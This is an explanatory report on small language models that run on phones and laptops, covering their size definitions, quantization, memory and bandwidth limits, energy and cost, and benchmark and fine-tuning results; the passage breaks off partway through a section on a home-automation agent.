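# Small language models on personal devices: what they can do, and whether they let small research teams compete with large AI labs

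## What is a small language model, and why run one on your own device?

A small language model is one that can run on a personal device, such as a phone, a laptop or a desktop computer with a single graphics card, fast enough for one user. In 2026 that usually means a model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Well-known assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use much larger models in data centres, so the user's device only sends the text and displays the reply. Small models do worse on most hard tasks, but they have improved quickly, and Google and Apple now build them into phones.

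### How language models work

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For any passage, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, the software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. A 9-billion-parameter model is a file containing 9 billion of these numbers. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including both the prompt and its own output.

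Training sets the parameters, which start out random. The training program runs the model over a stretch of text, checks how much probability it gave to each token that came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.30, and raising that chance to 50% would cut the loss to 0.69. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how this loss falls as parameters, data or compute (the number of arithmetic operations) increase. Before a run starts, developers also have to choose its hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters), and finding good ones usually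 takes many trial runs.

This first stage is called pretraining. The next stage, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a narrower set of examples, such as conversations or working code. Running the finished model takes far less calculation than training it. But the device has to fetch parameters from memory for each new token, so its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read data, measured in gigabytes per second) often matters more than its processor speed.

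A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, and an open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their strongest models, but some open-weight models come close to the frontier. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) used the open-weight GLM-5.2 as their frontier model, partly because they could then run every model under identical conditions. A model that runs on your own machine isn't necessarily open-weight. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) investigated how the language model that Apple installs on Macs works. Apple's licence bars reverse engineering, so Simon studied the model from outside by tracing which parts of its file the computer read and how much power the computer drew.

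### How small is small?

No agreed number of parameters separates small models from large ones. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) sets the upper limit at a few hundred million. *Less Is More* (2026), on putting a model into a mobile app, sets it at 3 billion. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025), on physics teaching in poorer regions, uses about 3 billion and sometimes 7 billion, and mentions other definitions that go up to 24 billion. *Small Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters, and *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) cites a definition that reaches roughly 30 billion.

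Much of this spread seems to come from the device each author has in mind. Authors thinking of phones settle near 3 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues chose their range to cover everything from smartwatches to tablets, and a laptop or a good graphics card allows 10 billion or more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the hardware into data centres, consumer hardware and edge devices. Consumer hardware means desktop graphics cards and fast processors, on which an individual can also fine-tune a model. Edge devices are phones, laptops and connected gadgets, many of which now have a chip designed to run models at low power.

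It makes more sense, then, to define a small model by where it can run. Suvarna and colleagues, following a 2025 paper by Belcak and others, define it as one that a consumer device can run with low delay for a single user. They call the distinction "practical rather than architectural", and give 10 billion parameters only as the cutoff it implies in 2026.

That number will become outdated, and two models that run on personal devices already exceed it. In July 2026 the company PrismML compressed a 27-billion-parameter model to fit in the memory an iPhone 17 Pro can spare. Apple runs a 20-billion-parameter model on its most capable devices by keeping most of it in storage. Conversely, a small model in a published experiment may never have run on a personal device. In *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing*, Shirali, Ooi and colleagues (2026) used models of 8 billion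 parameters or fewer to interpret readings from sensors in a home, but ran all of them through an online service. They note that "small" in their paper means only compact enough to consider for local use.

### How developers make one

The direct way to make a small model is to train it from scratch on carefully selected text. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes a recent case, a 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 22 trillion tokens, or about 13,000 tokens per parameter. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), that took some 2 × 10²³ operations. Compared with its previous generation, Liquid AI added scientific papers, whole code repositories and considerably more mathematics, and it reserved the last 3.5 trillion tokens for higher-quality material, including records of AI agents using software tools. The company then fine-tuned the model on another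 1.75 trillion tokens and applied reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. On the company's own tests, the model beats its older 2.6-billion-parameter model despite having 35% fewer parameters, so training data and methods matter a good deal, as well as size.

Distillation instead trains the small model on answers from a stronger one, often with the reasoning written out. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Shirali and colleagues used, by training an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on reasoning text from DeepSeek's own, far larger R1. This form of distillation needs only the stronger model's outputs, not its weights, so anyone who can query a model can try it. How much of the stronger model's ability carries over is disputed.

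Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, typically 4 instead of 16, without changing the number of parameters. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (PrismML, 2026) gives sizes and scores for a model taken well below 4 bits. The original, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 18 in a good 4-bit version. PrismML cut this to 5.9 gigabytes by limiting each parameter to three values (−1, 0 or +1, with a shared scale for each group), and to 3.9 by allowing only two. The average over 15 benchmarks fell from 85.0 to 80.5 and then to 76.1. In the smallest version, mathematics dropped only from 95.3 to 91.7, but agent tasks and tool use dropped from 80.0 to 66.0. PrismML's description of tool use as staying "within a few points" of the original is generous given that 14-point drop. Google reduces such losses in its Gemma models by simulating the rounding during training, so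 that the parameters adjust to it.

### The main families in late 2026

Google's Gemma 4 is an open-weight family in five sizes. The "E" in E2B and E4B stands for "effective". According to Google DeepMind, E2B has 2.3 billion parameters that do the main calculation, or 5.1 billion including large tables used only for quick lookups. Parameter counts therefore vary by source. Liquid AI, for example, lists E4B as an 8-billion-parameter model. The "A" in 26B A4B stands for "active", because this is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 128 groups of parameters, called experts, and picks 8 of them for each token, along with one that is always in use. In total, it uses about 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token. It runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model, but Google warns that all 26 billion parameters still have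 to fit in memory.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 small series has models of 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. VentureBeat reported at their release that the two smallest were for edge devices where battery life matters most, the 4-billion model for lightweight agents and the 9-billion model for reasoning. The series remains a standard point of comparison. Suvarna and colleagues picked the 9-billion model as one of the strongest of its size for command-line work, and Liquid AI measured LFM3 against it in October. Liquid AI also completed its previous family that month, and *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) lists its sizes as ranging from 230 million parameters to 24 billion, with 2 billion active. Meta has released a slimmed-down model, Muse Glimmer, which is meant for a single machine, as Dent reported in August in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* (2026).

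Many people will use small models without downloading anything. Apple builds two into its devices, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. The larger is a variation on the mixture-of-experts design, which normally switches experts at every token. That would be far too slow if the experts had to come from storage, so Apple's model selects a set of them while it processes the prompt, loads those into working memory and reselects only occasionally. Between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active, depending on the request. On Android, the built-in model is Gemini Nano. The Android Developers Blog (2026) reported in April that it was on more than 140 million devices, and 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) reported that the next version would come in two sizes, based on Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. New versions reach few phones at first.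 Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) counted seven that supported Nano 4 at the end of August.

| Family | Parameters | How a user gets it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | E2B: 2.3 billion effective (5.1 billion in all); E4B: 4.5 billion effective (8 billion in all); 12 billion; 25.2 billion (3.8 billion active); 30.7 billion | Download | Google DeepMind |
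| Qwen3.5 small series | 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion | Download | VentureBeat |
| LFM2.5 | 230 million to 24 billion (2 billion active) | Download | Liquid AI |
| LFM3 | 1.7 billion for text; about 2 billion for image and audio versions | Download | Liquid AI |
| Apple's on-device models | 3 billion; 20 billion (1 to 4 billion active) | Built into Apple devices | Apple |
| Gemini Nano 4 | Based on Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | Built into some Android phones | 9to5Google |

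### Reasons to run a model locally

Privacy is the reason people give most often for running a model locally. A local model can work on a medical letter or a company's source code without sending it to a data centre. It also works on a plane or behind a hospital firewall, without network delays. Phones can run small models fast enough for short jobs. Google measured Gemma 4 E2B at 47 tokens a second on the main processor of a Galaxy S26 Ultra, several times faster than most people read.

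Cost is another reason to run a model locally. Cloud providers usually charge developers by the token, and an agent, a program that has a model carry out a task in many steps, may call the model hundreds of times per task. PrismML puts the extra cost of running such a loop on a local machine at zero. That leaves out electricity, battery life and the price of the machine, but there is no charge per use, so people can experiment more freely.

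Running a model on their own device also lets researchers control which version they use. A company can change or withdraw a model it hosts, which may make earlier experiments impossible to repeat. A downloaded model doesn't change, and Google still offers the earlier generations of Gemma for download. Models built into phones lack this advantage. Gemini Nano's weights, for example, change through Google Play system updates, as the software agency ninetwothree explains, so the phone's owner does not choose the version.

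Running a model on your own device does not by itself guarantee privacy, however. Liquid AI suggests using LFM3 for jobs such as researching topics on the web and sending morning briefings over WhatsApp. Even if the model stays on the laptop, the search terms and the briefing pass through other companies' servers. An app can also log what its user types, wherever the model runs. Apple's assistant handles some requests with small models on the device, but sends complex reasoning and multi-step tool use to larger models on Apple's servers, some of them on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Apple promises that these servers never store user data or share it with anyone, including Apple. That promise may well be good, but it is a different kind of protection from keeping the data on the phone.

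These advantages matter little if the model cannot do the job. A model that fails a task once may succeed on a later try, so researchers often measure ability with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. This report covers what small models can do, how far they trail the frontier, and whether they change who can do AI research. According to Liquid AI, anyone with one graphics card can fine-tune any of the LFM3 models. A student can run experiments at that scale. Whether such experiments let a small team compete with a large lab depends on how often results from small models also hold for large ones, and on how much the lab gains from its extra compute.

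## What limits the size, speed and cost of a model on a phone or laptop?

A model has to fit in a device's working memory before its speed or price matters. The weights take up

weight memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

An 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per parameter, the format in which developers usually release models, and 4 GB at 4 bits. Actual quantized files are larger because they also contain the scales that turn the small whole numbers back into weights, and because developers often keep sensitive layers at higher precision. For example, PrismML gives a size of 18 GB for a good 4-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model, or 5.3 bits per parameter. On a MacBook Pro with a 4,096-token prompt, Apple measured 5.6 GB of memory in use for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at 4 bits and 17.5 GB at 16 bits.

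A phone can't give all its memory to one app. PrismML estimates that a model can use about 6 GB on a 12 GB iPhone. That limit seems approximate, since two 9-billion-parameter models ran on an iPhone 17 Pro with peak memory use of 6.9 GB in the phone benchmark that accompanies Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026). They left little room for the operating system and other apps. Eight of the 41 models in that benchmark failed to run on the phone, although the testers had picked only models that should fit in 8 GB.

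Laptops and desktops have far more memory than phones. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) found that the memory of consumer machines used for AI grew about 126-fold between 2012 and 2025, and the largest now have 128 to 512 GB. It also warned that rising memory prices could slow this growth. A memory shortage has since begun, and tbreak reports that Qualcomm presented the shared cache in its newest phone chip as a response to it.

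### The memory a conversation takes up

The weights are a fixed cost. A second demand on memory grows with every token of the conversation. As the model reads a token, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for it: a key, which later tokens use to judge whether this one is relevant to them, and a value, which is the information they take from it. Recomputing these lists at every step would be wasteful, so the software keeps them in the key-value cache:

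cache in bytes = 2 × layers × numbers per key × tokens × bytes per number

The cache stores a key and a value for each token in every layer. Each key has as many numbers as the model's width (the length of the list that represents each token inside the model), or a fraction of that if several parts of a layer share keys and values. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and a width of 4,096, and four parts of a layer share each key and value, so each key has 1,024 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, every token takes up 147,456 bytes, or about 0.15 megabytes. A 4,096-token prompt takes up 0.6 GB, and at around 30,000 tokens the cache is as large as the model's 4-bit weights. The device also has to read the cache again for each new token (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026), so the model slows down as a conversation gets longer.

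A phone may therefore not have enough memory for a model's full advertised context window. PrismML gives its compressed 27-billion-parameter model, Bonsai 27B, a window of 262,000 tokens. The smallest version leaves about 2 GB of an iPhone's 6 GB free, and Qwen3-8B could store fewer than 14,000 tokens in that space. Designers can shrink the cache by compressing keys and values into shorter lists. *RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with two older designs in models of about 1.5 billion parameters, and the compressed design made the best use of the hardware at every prompt and answer length tested.

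### Why writing an answer is slow

Because each token of an answer depends on the one before, the device has to read all the active weights from memory for every token, use each for one multiplication and one addition, and then start again from the beginning. Engineers estimate the time with the roofline model, which takes whichever of the two jobs is slower:

time per step = max(bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth, operations ÷ compute rate)

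A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token. The roofline formula gets its name from its shape on a chart of speed against operations per byte, where the line rises and then goes flat.

*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives typical figures for an ordinary computer processor: about one trillion operations a second, and 50 GB a second read from memory. The processor can therefore do 20 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A 4-bit model needs only 4 operations per byte, because each weight takes up half a byte and requires two operations. For an 8-billion-parameter model, fetching the weights takes 80 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes 16, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

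The same calculation works for phones. MacRumors (2026) lists the iPhone 17 Pro's memory bandwidth as 76.8 GB a second. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits has 4 GB of weights, so it can generate at most about 19 tokens a second. Apple (2026) advertises 50% more bandwidth for the iPhone 18 Pro, which would raise the limit to about 29. Android phones are in the same range. According to Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 product brief*, the chip supports memory at up to 5,300 MHz. Over the usual 64-bit connection, that gives about 85 GB a second, or a limit of about 21 tokens a second.

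Measured speeds fall somewhat short of this limit. On the iPhone 17 Pro, a 9-billion-parameter model can write at most 17 tokens a second, so a 256-token answer should take at least 15 seconds. Artificial Analysis tested two models of this size, and each took between 25 and 26.7 seconds, including the time to read a 1,024-token prompt. They therefore wrote at least 9.6 tokens a second, which is 56% of the limit.

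Other measurements suggest that such a shortfall is normal. The software tested in *LazyWeights* (2026) used 40% to 64% of the available bandwidth on a small Nvidia computer. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia data-centre chips. The slowest chip reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth and the fastest only 27%, so the fastest chip, with 11 times the bandwidth, generated text less than four times as fast as the slowest. The formula is best treated as an upper limit on speed, and it seems to be a better guide on devices with slow memory, such as phones and laptops.

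All of this applies only if the weights fit in memory. Otherwise, the device has to fetch some of them from storage for every token, and *LazyWeights* adds that time to the formula. Fast phone storage delivers around 4 GB a second, so fetching 1 GB per token adds a quarter of a second and keeps the model below four tokens a second.

### Why reading a long prompt is different

The device knows every token of a prompt in advance, so it can process them together, and one trip through the weights serves them all. Reading a 1,000-token prompt on the processor described above still takes only 80 milliseconds of fetching, but the arithmetic grows a thousandfold, to 16 seconds. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, give the point at which arithmetic takes over:

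break-even batch = bytes per parameter × compute rate ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

The figure is 5 tokens for that processor running a 4-bit model, and about 295 for a data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 running a 16-bit model.

Apple's M5 laptop chip has 28% more memory bandwidth than the M4, along with new circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in a language model. When Apple ran six models on both chips with a 4,096-token prompt, the M5 produced the first token 3.3 to 4.1 times sooner but wrote the rest only 19% to 27% faster. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) reports the same pattern on phones. Qualcomm's latest claims, as Android Authority reports them, include 50% faster prompt reading for 4-bit models but no figure for writing. A new chip can therefore cut the wait before a summary of a long document begins, but the summary itself appears only a little faster.

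This also explains much of data centres' cost advantage. A data centre can serve dozens of customers at once each time it reads the model's weights from memory. A phone normally handles one request at a time, as *MNN-AECS* (2025) notes, so most of its capacity for arithmetic goes unused while it generates text. Galanti and colleagues use that spare capacity to generate several attempts in parallel.

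### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models ease the bandwidth limit because the device reads only the active experts for each token. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 3.8 billion active parameters, so at 4 bits the device reads 1.9 GB per token. The iPhone 17 Pro's bandwidth would allow 40 tokens a second, compared with 6 for an ordinary model of the same total size. Mixture-of-experts models also need less arithmetic, so they process prompts faster. In the Artificial Analysis test, two mixture-of-experts models with about a billion active parameters finished the standard job in 5.7 seconds, less than a quarter of the time the 9-billion-parameter models took.

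At 4 bits per parameter, however, Gemma 4 26B A4B takes up at least 12.6 GB, more than the iPhone 17 Pro's total memory. Qualcomm claims that its newest phone chip can run mixture-of-experts models of up to 30 billion parameters, Android Authority reports. A model that size would take up 15 GB at 4 bits, which few phones could spare, so the phone would have to store it with fewer bits or regularly read parts of it from storage.

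Researchers disagree about whether mixture-of-experts models suit personal devices. In *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon and Narayan (2026) argue for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, because most experts sit unused when there is only one user. But they also describe personal machines as having plenty of memory and little bandwidth, and reading fewer weights per token helps most under those conditions. Their earlier study, *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), concluded that mixture-of-experts models made the best use of power on devices with large memories. These models probably suit a 128 GB desktop well, but the case for dense models is stronger on a phone, which has little memory to spare for idle experts.

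### What fewer bits cost

Quantization helps with both limits because it reduces the memory the weights take up and the number of bytes to read for each token. In 4-bit quantization, the software divides the weights into small groups, gives each group a scale, and rounds each weight to one of 16 multiples of that scale. With a scale of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.234 becomes the whole number 2, which the model later treats as 0.2. Many of these rounding errors cancel out when the model adds thousands of products. Better methods, such as GPTQ, also adjust the weights not yet rounded to compensate for earlier errors.

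Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested eight Qwen3 and Gemma models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, on three sets of 10,000 reasoning questions. Each step down in precision lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, and 4-bit models used 3 to 3.5 times less energy than 16-bit ones. On one of the sets, Qwen3-14B scored 54.5% at 16 bits, 52.0% at 8 and 49.0% at 4. The 16-bit Qwen3-4B scored 48.5% on the same set, which is within the margin of error of the 4-bit Qwen3-14B's score. Saad-Falcon and colleagues count this as a win for the larger model and advise choosing a larger model at 4 bits over a smaller one at 16. The result is better described as a tie, though the larger model did need slightly less memory (about 7 GB of weights instead of 8).

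Models labeled "4-bit" can also differ in quality. In the same study, Qwen3-4B at 4 bits scored 38.0% on an iPhone 16 Pro and 44.5% on a desktop Mac. The study attributes the gap to the phone's coarser quantization and limited memory.

Bonsai 27B stores each weight in well under 4 bits. A weight in its ternary (three-valued) version takes 1.58 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 3, and one in its two-valued version takes 1 bit. With the scales included, PrismML gives the effective sizes as 1.71 and 1.125 bits per weight, or 5.9 GB and 3.9 GB for the whole model. The bits per weight match a layout in which every 128 weights share one 16-bit scale.

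PrismML ran all its own tests with the model's reasoning mode on. Galanti and colleagues, none of whom work at PrismML, compared the 1-bit version with the original on four coding benchmarks, counting only the first attempt.

| Test | Original, 16 bits | Ternary | 1 bit | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (average of three benchmarks) | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | PrismML, the maker |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | PrismML, the maker |
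| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | PrismML, the maker |
| Images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | PrismML, the maker |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 89.3 | – | 85.5 | Galanti and colleagues |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 77.2 | – | 68.9 | Galanti and colleagues |
| LiveCodeBench (competition problems) | 16.8 | – | 14.6 | Galanti and colleagues |
| BigCodeBench (programs that use many libraries) | 26.7 | – | 19.2 | Galanti and colleagues |

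On the three coding benchmarks that both used, the 1-bit model lost an average of 4.8 points in the outside test and 6.8 in PrismML's own, so PrismML doesn't seem to have overstated its model's performance there. The loss looks larger on BigCodeBench, which PrismML's published suite leaves out. The 1-bit model solved 28% fewer of its problems than the original model did. No outside test in this group covers tool use, where PrismML's own figures show the largest loss.

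Using fewer bits doesn't always make a model faster. On Apple's M5 Max chip, PrismML reports up to 58 tokens a second for the ternary version and 87 for the 1-bit version, exactly the 1.5-fold gain expected from the file sizes. On Nvidia's much faster RTX 5090 graphics card, the speeds were 134 and 163, a gain of only 22%, so bandwidth was no longer the main limit. Galanti and colleagues found that, with four parallel attempts, the 1-bit model ran about 1.6 times faster than its 16-bit original on an M5 Pro but slower than the original on an M3 Max, although its weights are 14 times smaller. Their break-even formula helps explain this, because the break-even batch shrinks along with the bytes per parameter. A 1-bit model therefore reaches the arithmetic limit at a batch 14 times smaller, and after that its speed depends on how well each chip handles 1-bit arithmetic.

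### Heat and battery

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured an iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3-4B at 4 bits. The phone drew 9.5 watts and took 36.8 seconds per question, which comes to about 350 joules. Its battery holds about 50,000 joules, enough for roughly 140 questions if the phone did nothing else. With the same model at 16 bits, the phone drew 12 watts for 92.5 seconds per question, so a full charge would cover about 45 questions.

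Nearly all of that power turns into heat inside a thin case with no fan, and a phone that gets too hot slows its chip down. Short tests miss this effect. Liquid AI, which runs the phone measurements for Artificial Analysis, tests in a climate-controlled facility so that the results are repeatable, and a phone in a warm pocket may do worse. For the iPhone 18 Pro, Apple moved the memory out of the chip's cooling path and tripled the surface area of the vapor chamber that spreads the heat. It claims these changes improve sustained performance by up to 40%. Software can also help. *MNN-AECS* describes a method that saves energy by choosing which processor cores generate the text.

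To compare devices, Saad-Falcon and colleagues proposed "intelligence per watt", a model's accuracy divided by the power the chip draws. By this measure, the best local combination of model and chip improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with a factor of 3.1 from better models and 1.7 from better chips. Not all of this gain came from small models as this report defines them, because the best local model in 2025 was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model that needs a computer with a very large memory.

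Accuracy per watt also favours slow devices, because it ignores how long the work takes. The iPhone scored about seven times as high as a desktop Mac on this measure. On accuracy per joule, which accounts for the total energy used, it scored only twice as high as the Mac and 1.3 times as high as an Nvidia workstation card.

The study's comparison with data centres is less certain. An Nvidia B200 data-centre chip delivered 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as the Mac when running Qwen3-8B one question at a time. But the published figures imply that the Mac drew about 350 watts, while the lowest figure in the study's hardware list is 145 watts, presumably for the same machine. If 145 watts is right, the gap disappears.

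Batching, however, makes a large difference. When the B200 handled 64 questions at once, its energy use per question fell from 6,449 joules to 548. The Mac used 11 to 28 times as much, depending on which power figure is correct. The paper acknowledges that testing one question at a time understates what data centres can do. It also estimates that sending easy questions to small local models, and the rest to a 235-billion-parameter model in the cloud, would cut energy use by 60% to 80%. It attributes most of that saving to using smaller models, so running a small model in a data centre would achieve much of it too.

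### The price of a million tokens

The electricity for a million tokens, in kilowatt-hours, is the device's power in watts divided by 3.6 times its speed in tokens per second. Suppose an iPhone 18 Pro runs an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and draws 10 watts while producing 17 tokens a second, 60% of the limit set by its memory bandwidth. A million tokens would then take 16 hours and use 0.16 kilowatt-hours, which is around ten full battery charges and costs about 3 cents at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

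The hosted price is low too. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list Qwen3-8B on the OpenRouter marketplace at 3.5 cents per million prompt tokens and 13.8 cents per million output tokens. Counting only electricity, the phone is cheaper by about 11 cents per million output tokens. The hosted prices date from August 2025, and any fall since then would narrow that gap.

Including the price of the hardware changes the result. The iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199, which adds about 74 cents per million tokens if the phone generates text non-stop for three years, or about $18 at a more realistic hour a day. The same marketplace sold a million output tokens from gpt-oss-120b, a far more capable model than any that fits on the phone, for 60 cents. Someone who already owns the phone can reasonably leave its price out. For anyone else, renting a model is cheaper, so they would need another reason, such as privacy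 or working offline, to buy a device to run one.

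## Which tasks can a small local model do well?

Small local models do best on short jobs with one clear output, such as choosing which function to call, solving a competition mathematics problem or sorting a request into a category. After fine-tuning, a model with half a billion parameters can beat an untuned frontier model at one narrow task. Small models are much less reliable at planning, at writing code for an unfamiliar library and at recognising when they should do nothing.

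### A benchmark for phones

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis published ability scores for 41 compressed versions of small models, 33 of which ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. It tested the files a phone would load, at 4 bits per parameter or fewer, whereas developers usually publish scores for the uncompressed model. Liquid AI measured how fast the models ran and also makes several of the top-ranked ones, but Artificial Analysis ran the ability tests itself and checked Liquid AI's method for measuring speed.

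The benchmark leaves out the long tasks that Artificial Analysis uses to compare frontier models, such as those in GDPval-AA v2 and Terminal-Bench v2.1. Small models rarely finish these tasks, so nearly all of them would score close to zero and the results wouldn't show which is better. A good score on the phone benchmark is therefore not evidence that a model can handle a job with dozens of steps.

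Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* describes five tests, which count equally towards the average. One covers factual recall, where small models are weakest. The table shows the other four.

| Test | What the model has to do | Leading result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling (BFCL, 640 tasks) | Pick the right function, complete a task over several turns, or decline when no function fits | 77%, Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning off |
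| Instruction following (IFBench, 294 prompts) | Meet every checkable demand in the prompt, such as a word count | 59%, LFM2.5-2.6B |
| Science (GPQA Diamond, 198 questions) | Answer graduate-level questions with four options | 79%, Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning off |
| Mathematics (MATH-500, 500 problems) | Solve high-school competition problems | 96% for Nanbeige4.2-3B, in third place |

The mathematics test is now almost too easy to distinguish the best small models from one another, but even the best model broke at least one instruction in 41% of the prompts on the instruction-following test. On the tool-calling test, Artificial Analysis counted a call as a failure if the phone's software could not execute it, even if a person could tell what the call was meant to do.

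Nanbeige4.2-3B and LFM2.5-2.6B tied for the highest overall average, 63, just ahead of two models about three times their size, Ornith-1.0-9B (62) and Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning on (61). Without the factual test, which gives credit for declining to guess, LFM2.5-2.6B would rank below the other three.

### Why a model that reasons at length can lose

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This usually improves the answer, but the phone has to generate every token of the reasoning. Artificial Analysis limited each model to a context window of 16,000 tokens and marked an attempt wrong if the model ran out of room before answering. Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning on hit that limit in 29% of its responses. It wrote 74.5 million tokens over the whole benchmark, 14 times as many as Gemma 4 E4B with reasoning on, though the two models scored within two points of each other.

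Artificial Analysis also calculated scores with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and with each answer cut off at the number of tokens the phone can generate in one minute.

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | One minute on an iPhone 17 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 65 | 18 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 64 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning on | 61 | 64 | 14 |
| Ling 3.0 Tiny | 59 | 66 | – |
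| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | – | 47 |

Nanbeige4.2-3B generates 14 tokens a second on the iPhone, or about 850 in a minute, so it usually runs out of time before it finishes reasoning and gives an answer. Using the full 16,000 tokens would take 19 minutes. LFM2.5-8B-A1B ranks first under the one-minute limit because it is a mixture-of-experts model and generates tokens much faster. Gemma 4 E4B with reasoning off ranks third and scores 44.

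The 64,000-token scores are of little use for phones, which lack the memory for a window that long. Even at 55 tokens a second, an answer of that length would take about 20 minutes. The scores are probably a better guide to what the same models can do on a laptop with enough memory.

The one-minute ranking seems closest to ordinary phone use. Artificial Analysis calls its own 16,000-token limit lenient, since real apps often allow fewer than 4,000. The one-minute scores are also a little generous, because they ignore the time the phone needs to read the prompt. Newer phones will help somewhat. Artificial Analysis' live results page, *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, now covers the iPhone 18 Pro. If Apple's 50% increase in memory bandwidth carried over fully to writing speed, Nanbeige4.2-3B would write about 1,300 tokens a minute, which is probably still too few for most of its reasoning.

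### Fine-tuning for one narrow task

All the models in the phone benchmark are general-purpose, but someone who needs the same job done thousands of times can fine-tune a small model for it. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) tried this on relation extraction, which means finding the links a text states between people, places or organisations. In their version, the model gets a sentence with two marked names and chooses the relation between them from a fixed list, for example that a person works for a company.

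Researchers fine-tuned five models with between 360 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 200,000 labelled examples. Each run on a model with fewer than a billion parameters took about 16 hours on one consumer graphics card. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of real links that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. On average over seven general datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.69 without any fine-tuning, while the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 0.83.

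However, the half-billion-parameter model's prompts included two worked examples, while the frontier models' prompts included none. When Christou and Tsoumakas trained and tested the small model without examples, it scored 0.71, barely ahead of GPT-5.4. The result is more solid at 3 billion parameters, where a fine-tuned Llama model scored 0.82 with no examples in the prompt. GPT-5.4 also ran with its reasoning off, the default setting. Christou and Tsoumakas did not test a frontier model with worked examples, more reasoning or fine-tuning, any of which would probably have narrowed the gap.

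Christou and Tsoumakas also fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older type of model that assigns labels and cannot hold a conversation. It has only 125 million parameters, but it also averaged 0.83. The advantage therefore comes from training on the task, as they point out.

The largest gap was on a dataset of passages from fiction, where the best fine-tuned models scored about 0.75 and the frontier models about 0.33. GPT-4o wrote the labels for that dataset, and 90 of the 137 relations it used are missing from the dataset's official list. Fine-tuning on those labels can teach a model GPT-4o's labeling patterns, which a model without that training can't predict. With only the 48 official relations, the scores were 0.76 and about 0.45. The comparison is fairer on a dataset of biographies labeled by humans, where the fine-tuned score was 0.92 and GPT-5.4's was 0.83.

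Fine-tuning can also fail in odd ways. One 3-billion-parameter model scored zero because it wrote reasoning instead of the label, and another scored 0.28 because it used labels from the wrong dataset. Both worked normally once they were retrained and tested with two examples in the prompt, so a fine-tuned model needs testing with exactly the prompts it will receive in use.

### Five kinds of call in a home-automation system

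An agent calls its model for several different jobs, and the jobs vary a lot in difficulty. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, measured this in Wactorz, an open-source system that controls lights, locks and other devices. Wactorz uses a language model to

- sort a user's request into one of four types
- classify questions about managing the home, such as a request to list its devices
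- turn a command into instructions for particular devices
- plan an automation, such as a light that comes on when a door opens
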